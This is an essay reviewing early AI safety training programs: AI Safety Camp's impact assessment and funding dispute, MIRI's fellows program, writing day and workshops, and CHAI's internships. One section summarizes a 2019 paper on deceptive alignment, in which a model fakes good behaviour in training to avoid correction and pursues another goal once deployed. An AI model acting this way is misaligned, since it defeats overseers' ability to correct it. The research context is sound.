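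Arb also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, held between 2020 and 2022. Not counting work that grew from their camp projects, 21 had published on AI or AI safety after the camp and nothing before it. Arb then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9%, who had plausibly changed course because of the camp. Holton trusted this figure most and widened it to a range of 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence.

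Arb estimated the cost of each new researcher by dividing the camp's annual budget by the number of participants who would become researchers. The organizers had proposed a budget of $60,000 to $300,000. Arb assumed 100 participants, so if 5 to 10% became researchers, the camp would produce five to ten.

| Annual budget | 5 new researchers | 10 new researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 each | $6,000 each |
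| $300,000 | $60,000 each | $30,000 each |

Arb's summary gives the cost as $12,000 to $30,000, which leaves out the cheapest and most expensive cases. The full range is $6,000 to $60,000. For comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund paid an average of $53,000 a year for someone to build up their skills.

### How far to trust the estimate

With so few people, eight out of 101 is compatible with a true conversion rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Arb's 101 may also include a few people who never came, since the camp's fact sheet says that those three camps accepted 104 people and 91 joined.

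A larger problem is that everyone who applied was already interested in AI safety. Some of the eight would probably have entered the field without the camp, and a first publication after the camp doesn't show that the camp caused it. Arb could have learned more by also tracking rejected applicants. The sixth camp alone accepted 49 of 229 applicants. If many of the other 180 had also gone into AI safety, the camp would deserve less credit. The accepted applicants were presumably stronger to begin with, but even a rough comparison would have helped.

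The estimate could also be too low. Some people do useful work without publishing, and an experienced AI researcher who switched to safety because of the camp would not have been among the eight.

The cost estimate combines a conversion rate from small camps with the budget of a much larger one. The three camps Arb tracked had 22 to 45 participants each and cost about $24,000 in total, apparently without pay for the organizers. Nobody knew whether a camp of 100 people would produce researchers at the same rate.

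Arb was also close to the camp. Both of its directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were alumni with friends in the community, and Arb let the organizers comment on a draft. Leech is the report's example of a typical researcher the camp had produced. Holton, who had no connection to the camp, did the investigation. He wrote that he had expected to find almost nobody whose path the camp had changed, and was surprised by how many he found. I think the assessment is good evidence that the camp brought some people into the field, but weak evidence about how many.

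The evidence is weaker still for 2019, because the three camps Arb tracked were online and the Madrid camp was in person. Arb thought the earlier camps had probably attracted people who were already more committed, which would mean fewer people entered the field only because of the camp. But one alumnus of the 2018 camp said its main benefit had been encouragement to take the work seriously, and guessed that this worked 20 times better in person. If Arb's rate applied to the 28 people in Madrid, the camp would have produced between one and three new researchers.

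Credit is also hard to divide between programs. One commenter on the assessment started in alignment at a camp, then attended MATS, a more selective program where established researchers mentor newcomers, and later got a grant for independent research. If the camp, MATS and the grantmaker each counted that person as their own success, the field would seem to have three new researchers instead of one. A MATS organizer added that MATS mostly speeds up people who might have entered the field anyway, so its cost per researcher would not be comparable to the camp's.

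### The critics and the organizers' reply

The assessment came out while the camp was running out of money. AI Safety Camp warned that the ninth camp, then under way, might be the last, and asked for at least $28,000 to hold a minimal version the next year.

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, thought there was a good chance that funders had rejected the camp for a sound reason. In a comment on AI Safety Camp's appeal dated 25 January 2024, Kwa argued that the best newcomers would now choose MATS. Only two of the papers the camp listed were from 2022 or later, and neither had appeared at a top conference. Kwa also questioned the judgment of Remmelt Ellen, one of the two organizers, who had promoted another writer's arguments that AI could never be made safe. Kwa was 90% sure those arguments were worthless.

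Kwa objected to who had paid for the assessment, and also argued that a count of new researchers is a poor measure of a program's value, because a few researchers produce most of the valuable work in a field. Kwa wanted someone to measure the research that recent alumni had gone on to do.

Linsefors replied that the camp was deliberately less selective than MATS. She wrote that anyone who thought MATS was enough would have to believe both that only the most talented people matter and that MATS never rejects any of them. Some people had got into MATS after attending the camp, which suggested that the camp could find talent before more selective programs recognized it. She also said that the list of papers covered only work done at the camp, but that most of the benefit came from what people learned there.

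She agreed that a few people do most of the important work, and said the camp had some very successful alumni, but she was less certain how many would have succeeded without it. One alumnus, who had given the camp €5,000, thought there was a good chance they would never have become an alignment researcher without it. Ellen accepted that Arb's ties to the camp were a reason to take its report "with a grain of salt".

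I think Linsefors had a good answer to the comparison with MATS, but Kwa's point about measuring the wrong thing still stands. Neither was arguing mainly about the 2018 and 2019 camps. Kwa had heard from colleagues that the camp used to be good. Habryka had by then recommended against funding a later camp, but he still felt good about the fund's earlier grants and thought the quality of the project leaders had since fallen.

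AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* reported that the ninth camp had 159 participants and a staff of two, and that the organizers had raised enough money for another. AI Safety Camp (2025) reported that the tenth ran online from January to April 2025 with 31 teams. By then the organizers had largely stopped relying on senior researchers. Anyone could apply to lead a project, and the camp helped them find a team. Shortly before the tenth camp began, the organizers were still looking for money to run an eleventh. By August 2026, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported the camp in its early years, had decided to close the fund.

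## Summer programs and internships at MIRI and CHAI

Newcomers could work beside senior researchers at MIRI and CHAI, whereas AI Safety Camp's organizers had to email such researchers and hope for a reply. MIRI brought groups to a house on the California coast for a few days or weeks, taught them how its staff thought about AI risk, and looked for people to hire. CHAI took a few students at a time and gave each a research project, a PhD student as a mentor, and the goal of publishing a paper.

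### The 2019 Summer Fellows Program

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program ran for the fifth time from 9 to 24 August 2019. MIRI ran it with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills and had a venue in Bodega Bay, two hours' drive from Berkeley. MIRI invited applications from mathematicians and programmers seriously interested in technical alignment work. Food and lodging were free, but participants had to stay on site throughout and have no large deadlines just afterward. Applications closed on 31 March, and finalists had one or two interviews over Skype.

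The organizers wanted to improve four skills. Participants would learn to understand their own thinking so they could correct for biases and blind spots. They would practice "deconfusion", which included noticing gaps in arguments, especially in predictions about AI. They would learn what leading researchers disagreed about, well enough to judge a proposal for themselves. They would also try research, from finding a good question to explaining their progress to others. The program combined an overview of CFAR's material, a broad introduction to MIRI's view of AI safety, and several days of work on open problems with MIRI staff.

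It was hard to get in. MIRI (2018) reported more than 170 applications for 30 places in 2018, up from 50 for 20 places the year before. The 2019 figures don't seem to be public. A student who wanted to train neural networks would have been a poor fit. The organizers wrote in the comments on the LessWrong announcement, *MIRI Summer Fellows Program* (2019), that they were mainly looking for people interested in the problems MIRI had set out in *Embedded Agency*.

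### The writing day

On 22 August the participants had a whole day to write posts for the AI Alignment Forum. Most newcomers could not post there directly, so this was an unusual chance to share rough ideas with the field. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) lists 32 posts under 25 names, not counting the announcement. MIRI staff wrote a few of them. The organizers had held a similar day on 10 July 2018, when the Forum's beta opened, and *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* lists 28 posts from it.

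The 2019 post with the most votes is Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem*, about situations where committing first is an advantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit as early as possible, perhaps before learning whether it is wise, and if both commit, they crash. Kokotajlo worried that advanced AI systems could get into similar races.

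John Wentworth's *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* was more mathematical. Logical induction is MIRI's method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It treats the probabilities as market prices, which are acceptable if no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Wentworth argued that, conversely, any method meeting this standard can be represented as a market.

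The posts have about 270 comments on the Forum, more than half of them on four posts: Kokotajlo's two, one by Abram Demski of MIRI, and one by Evan Hubinger, who had attended the program the year before. Eight posts have no comments, including Wentworth's post on markets. A beginner who wrote a post that day could easily have received no replies online, but could ask the MIRI researchers on site.

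MIRI called the program "very successful" in its next newsletter, without explaining how it had judged this, and highlighted posts by Wentworth, Kokotajlo, Hubinger and Adele Lopez. One of Wentworth's posts was about abstraction, later the main subject of his independent research. Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, left in 2024, and led the writing of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. The program's contribution can't be judged from either career, since both men could already write original posts in a day.

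### "Risks from Learned Optimization"

The best-documented result of MIRI's training is a paper that Hubinger and four others released in June 2019. He told its history in the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020). As a student at Harvey Mudd College, Hubinger ran the effective altruism club and met MIRI staff at an effective altruism conference. They invited him to a programming internship, during which he attended the 2018 Summer Fellows Program. People at the program were discussing "optimization daemons", the idea that a trained model might pursue something other than what its developers had trained it for. Hubinger and some other participants decided to investigate.

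*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced terms that researchers still use. A "mesa-optimizer" is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. "Outer alignment" is the problem of choosing a good goal to train the model on, and "inner alignment" is the problem of making the model's own goal match it.

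Hubinger's usual illustration is a model that learns to solve small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. A model trying to reach the exit and a model trying to reach the arrow behave identically in these mazes, and differ only when someone puts the arrow in the middle of a larger maze. In a worse case, which the paper calls deceptive alignment, a model with the wrong goal recognizes that it is in training and heads for the exit to avoid being corrected, then goes for the arrow once it is in use. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Hubinger acknowledged that researchers had no examples of this and said he was less certain about it than about some of the paper's other arguments.

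MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) supports his account of where the paper came from. Hubinger was a research intern, Scott Garrabrant was on staff, and the other three authors were outside collaborators. MIRI's 2018 summer update also lists early research on this problem among the interns' projects. The program therefore supplied the topic and brought together at least some of the authors, but they worked on the paper for most of a year after the program ended.

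It is less clear that MIRI brought Hubinger into the field, because he had been reading LessWrong's founding essays since around the end of high school and was already looking for a career that would do the most good. The program gave him a research problem and collaborators, and the paper led to an internship with Paul Christiano at OpenAI. He then returned to MIRI as a researcher and later moved to the AI company Anthropic.

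### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

MIRI and CFAR also ran shorter workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) about every two months. The organizers described them as five days long, although MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* gives four. MIRI paid all expenses, including flights from anywhere in the world. It recruited heavily among functional programmers, who write software in a style close to mathematics, because it thought their way of thinking suited the problem.

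MIRI ran the workshops partly to find staff. It held eight in 2018 and wanted to hire ten researchers by the end of 2019. By its own count, one participant from 2018 joined full-time and four became interns. About ten more had good prospects of joining within a year, and several had gone to other safety organizations. At around 20 people each, the eight workshops would have had about 160 places, so most participants did not quickly take a job in the field.

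In *AIRCS Workshop*, Arthur, a French computer scientist who had worked on logic, describes applying to MIRI in 2019. He applied after MIRI's recruiter, Buck Shlegeris, encouraged software engineers in effective altruism to do so. He passed a quiz and two interviews. Before deciding whether to offer him an internship, MIRI invited him to a workshop and asked him to do a well-paid two-day programming test.

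Most sessions lasted 70 minutes and took place in small groups. Many taught CFAR's thinking techniques, which participants practiced on problems from their own lives. Participants also did a lot of "circling", a group exercise in noticing feelings and putting them into words. One participant asked why they were doing this when they had only four days and were supposed to be talking about AI. Some participants were new to AI safety, while one was doing a PhD related to it.

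Arthur found the exercises awkward because his most pressing personal problem was needing a job, and the people helping him with it might decide whether he got one. He also left without learning what he could do about alignment or why the staff thought the danger was so great. When he asked, a staff member suggested reading the Alignment Forum and writing down any ideas he had. MIRI turned him down half a week later.

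Shlegeris replied in the comments on *AIRCS Workshop* that the awkwardness was real and he wished he knew how to avoid it. He had suspected that Arthur didn't know enough about AI safety, and the workshop confirmed this. Anna Salamon of CFAR wrote that AIRCS was a long-term investment. Some people went straight to MIRI, some came back several times over months or years, and others went to other organizations or learned that the field wasn't for them. She counted all of these as good outcomes. Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer who had joined MIRI, said he had very much enjoyed working there. He had been to eight or ten workshops, partly to learn how to talk about AI risk with other programmers.

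Kmett and Salamon both had reasons to speak well of the program, and Arthur wrote after being rejected. But he wrote generously about the staff, and nobody disputed his main complaint, that the workshop was also a job interview.

### What private research meant for newcomers

Arthur wrote that, like almost everyone, he wasn't sure exactly what MIRI did. Part of his confusion was hard to avoid, because by then MIRI was keeping much of its work secret. MIRI announced in its *2018 Update*, published in November 2018, that most results would stay inside the organization unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

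MIRI gave several reasons for keeping research private. A better theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and it was hard to predict which ideas would. Its researchers reported thinking more freely in meetings when everyone knew that nothing said there would be shared outside. Writing for outsiders also took time, and MIRI doubted that outsiders would get much from half-formed ideas. It acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers who cared about the same problems, and suggested that they get in touch or consider joining.

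Newcomers could read *Embedded Agency* and follow the older research on the Forum, but they couldn't study most of the newer projects for which MIRI was recruiting programmers, so they had to decide largely on trust whether to apply. An intern who worked on a private project might also have had little to show a university or another employer afterward.

The policy did not cover everything. Several interns published their work in 2018, and the writing day took place nine months after the announcement. In 2021, when Hubinger was at MIRI, he said his research was public and nearly all on the Forum. But MIRI had also written that it was aiming only at direct research progress, not at building the field. That is hard to reconcile with running a summer program and eight workshops in one year, unless MIRI saw them mostly as a way to find colleagues.

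### CHAI's internship

CHAI, by contrast, sent most of its papers to the most selective mainstream conferences because its researchers wanted the rest of the AI profession to adopt their ideas. In Russell (2020), *Progress Report*, the center explains that it did not want this work to stay within a "small and cloistered" safety community.

According to CHAI's *Congratulations to Our 2017/2018 Intern Cohort!* (2019), interns spent a semester at the center, each with their own project and a PhD student who advised them from start to publication. They also attended seminars and got a sense of what a PhD would be like. One intern, Matthew Rahtz, said he left with a very different view of what kind of research was valuable.

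*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* is an example of research that interns helped produce. It appeared in 2019 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Its first author was Rohin Shah, the PhD student who wrote the Alignment Newsletter. Two of his four co-authors, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and Jordan Alexander, had been interns, and the other two, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, were professors.

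The paper is about what a robot can learn from a room before anyone gives it instructions. If an unbroken vase stands in the middle of the floor, people must have been walking around it, which suggests that they don't want it broken, even if nobody told the robot so. The algorithm works backward from the state of the room to infer which preferences would have led people to leave it that way. To do this, it needs a model of how people's actions change their surroundings. The result helps explain why doing nothing is often fairly safe. People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves.

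The CHAI intern's project was self-contained and used standard methods, and reviewers outside the alignment community could assess the result. An intern could then use the paper to apply to a PhD program or an AI company. The projects at MIRI's summer program were more open-ended and gave participants more freedom to choose a question, but many of the results were blog posts that few people outside the community would have known how to judge.

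CHAI named nine interns from its first two cohorts. Beth Barnes went on to work at DeepMind and later founded METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI systems. Chris Cundy started a PhD at Stanford and later joined FAR.AI, a safety research organization. Alex Turner tied with two MIRI researchers for first place in a round of the AI Alignment Prize and later joined Google DeepMind.

No list of the 2019 interns seems to be public, but CHAI's *Summer 2020 Interns* (2020) describes the next summer's group. The eight interns included undergraduates from Harvard, Berkeley and the University of Hong Kong, master's students, a PhD student from Warwick, and a mathematics graduate who had worked in finance. Most of their projects were in machine learning, such as defending AI systems against opponents that exploit their weaknesses. Their mentors worked with them online because of the pandemic.

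CHAI also held an annual workshop for professors, researchers and graduate students worried about existential risk from AI. Attendance rose from 30 in 2017 to 50 in 2018 and 90 in 2019. Each year included some newcomers, but CHAI chose participants from past attendees' recommendations. According to CHAI's own report, a little over half of the 150 people at the 2020 workshop said they had made significant changes to their work because of it, but the report doesn't define "significant".

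### Who got in

The programs looked for different people, as the table shows.

| Program | Length | Whom it suited | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI Summer Fellows Program | About two weeks | Mathematicians and programmers interested in theory | Application and interviews |
| AIRCS workshops | Four or five days | Programmers and computer scientists, often from outside the field | Application or invitation |
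| MIRI internship | About ten weeks | Mathematicians and software engineers | Application or invitation, sometimes after a workshop |
| CHAI internship | A semester or summer | Undergraduates and graduate students interested in machine learning | Application |

All of the programs were in or near the San Francisco Bay Area in 2019. AIRCS was the easiest to attend for someone abroad with little money, because MIRI offered to pay for flights. A semester in Berkeley required much more time away from home than a two-week program, which could fit around a job.

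Personal connections helped at both institutions. Hubinger's internship began with a meeting at a conference. martinfukui (2019) advertised CHAI's 2020 internship on LessWrong in *CHAI Internship applications are due by 12/15* and wrote that CHAI relied on word of mouth. The two institutions also drew on the same small group of people. CHAI (2018) listed the participants in a weekend workshop for both sets of interns that August, including Turner, Hubinger, and Linda Linsefors, who had started AI Safety Camp. CHAI students also advised people who had attended AIRCS. This overlap makes it as hard to divide credit between MIRI and CHAI as it was between AI Safety Camp and MATS.

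Lists of successful alumni also do not show what those people would have done without the programs. As with AI Safety Camp, a comparison with rejected applicants would help. Neither MIRI nor CHAI seems to have published one, although MIRI turned away about 140 people from its 2018 summer program alone.

Asking participants directly can provide some evidence of a program's value. *My experience on a summer research programme* (Sevilla, 2019) describes a different fellowship that summer, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. In the comments, one of the fellowship's directors reported that ten of the 11 fellows rated it 9 or 10 out of 10 when comparing it with what they would have done otherwise. The director was cautious about the result because the program's value would depend on what the fellows did later in their careers. The fellows may also have found it hard to imagine a better summer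 when they had just enjoyed this one.

CHAI's courses provide a clearer example of someone changing research direction. Jaime Fernández Fisac, later a professor at Princeton, first became interested in the center's work when he took Russell's 2016 class on human-compatible AI. He was already a PhD student at Berkeley, so the class seems to have influenced his choice of research topic more than his decision to become a researcher.

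The pandemic interrupted MIRI's programs. Hubinger said in July 2020 that the Summer Fellows Program was not running, and the last AIRCS workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020. As of 2023, MIRI had no plans for more workshops, and it has since turned mainly to policy and public communication. CHAI still takes interns, and it recently listed mentors whose interests range from how AI systems handle unfamiliar situations to how social media feeds affect political conflict.
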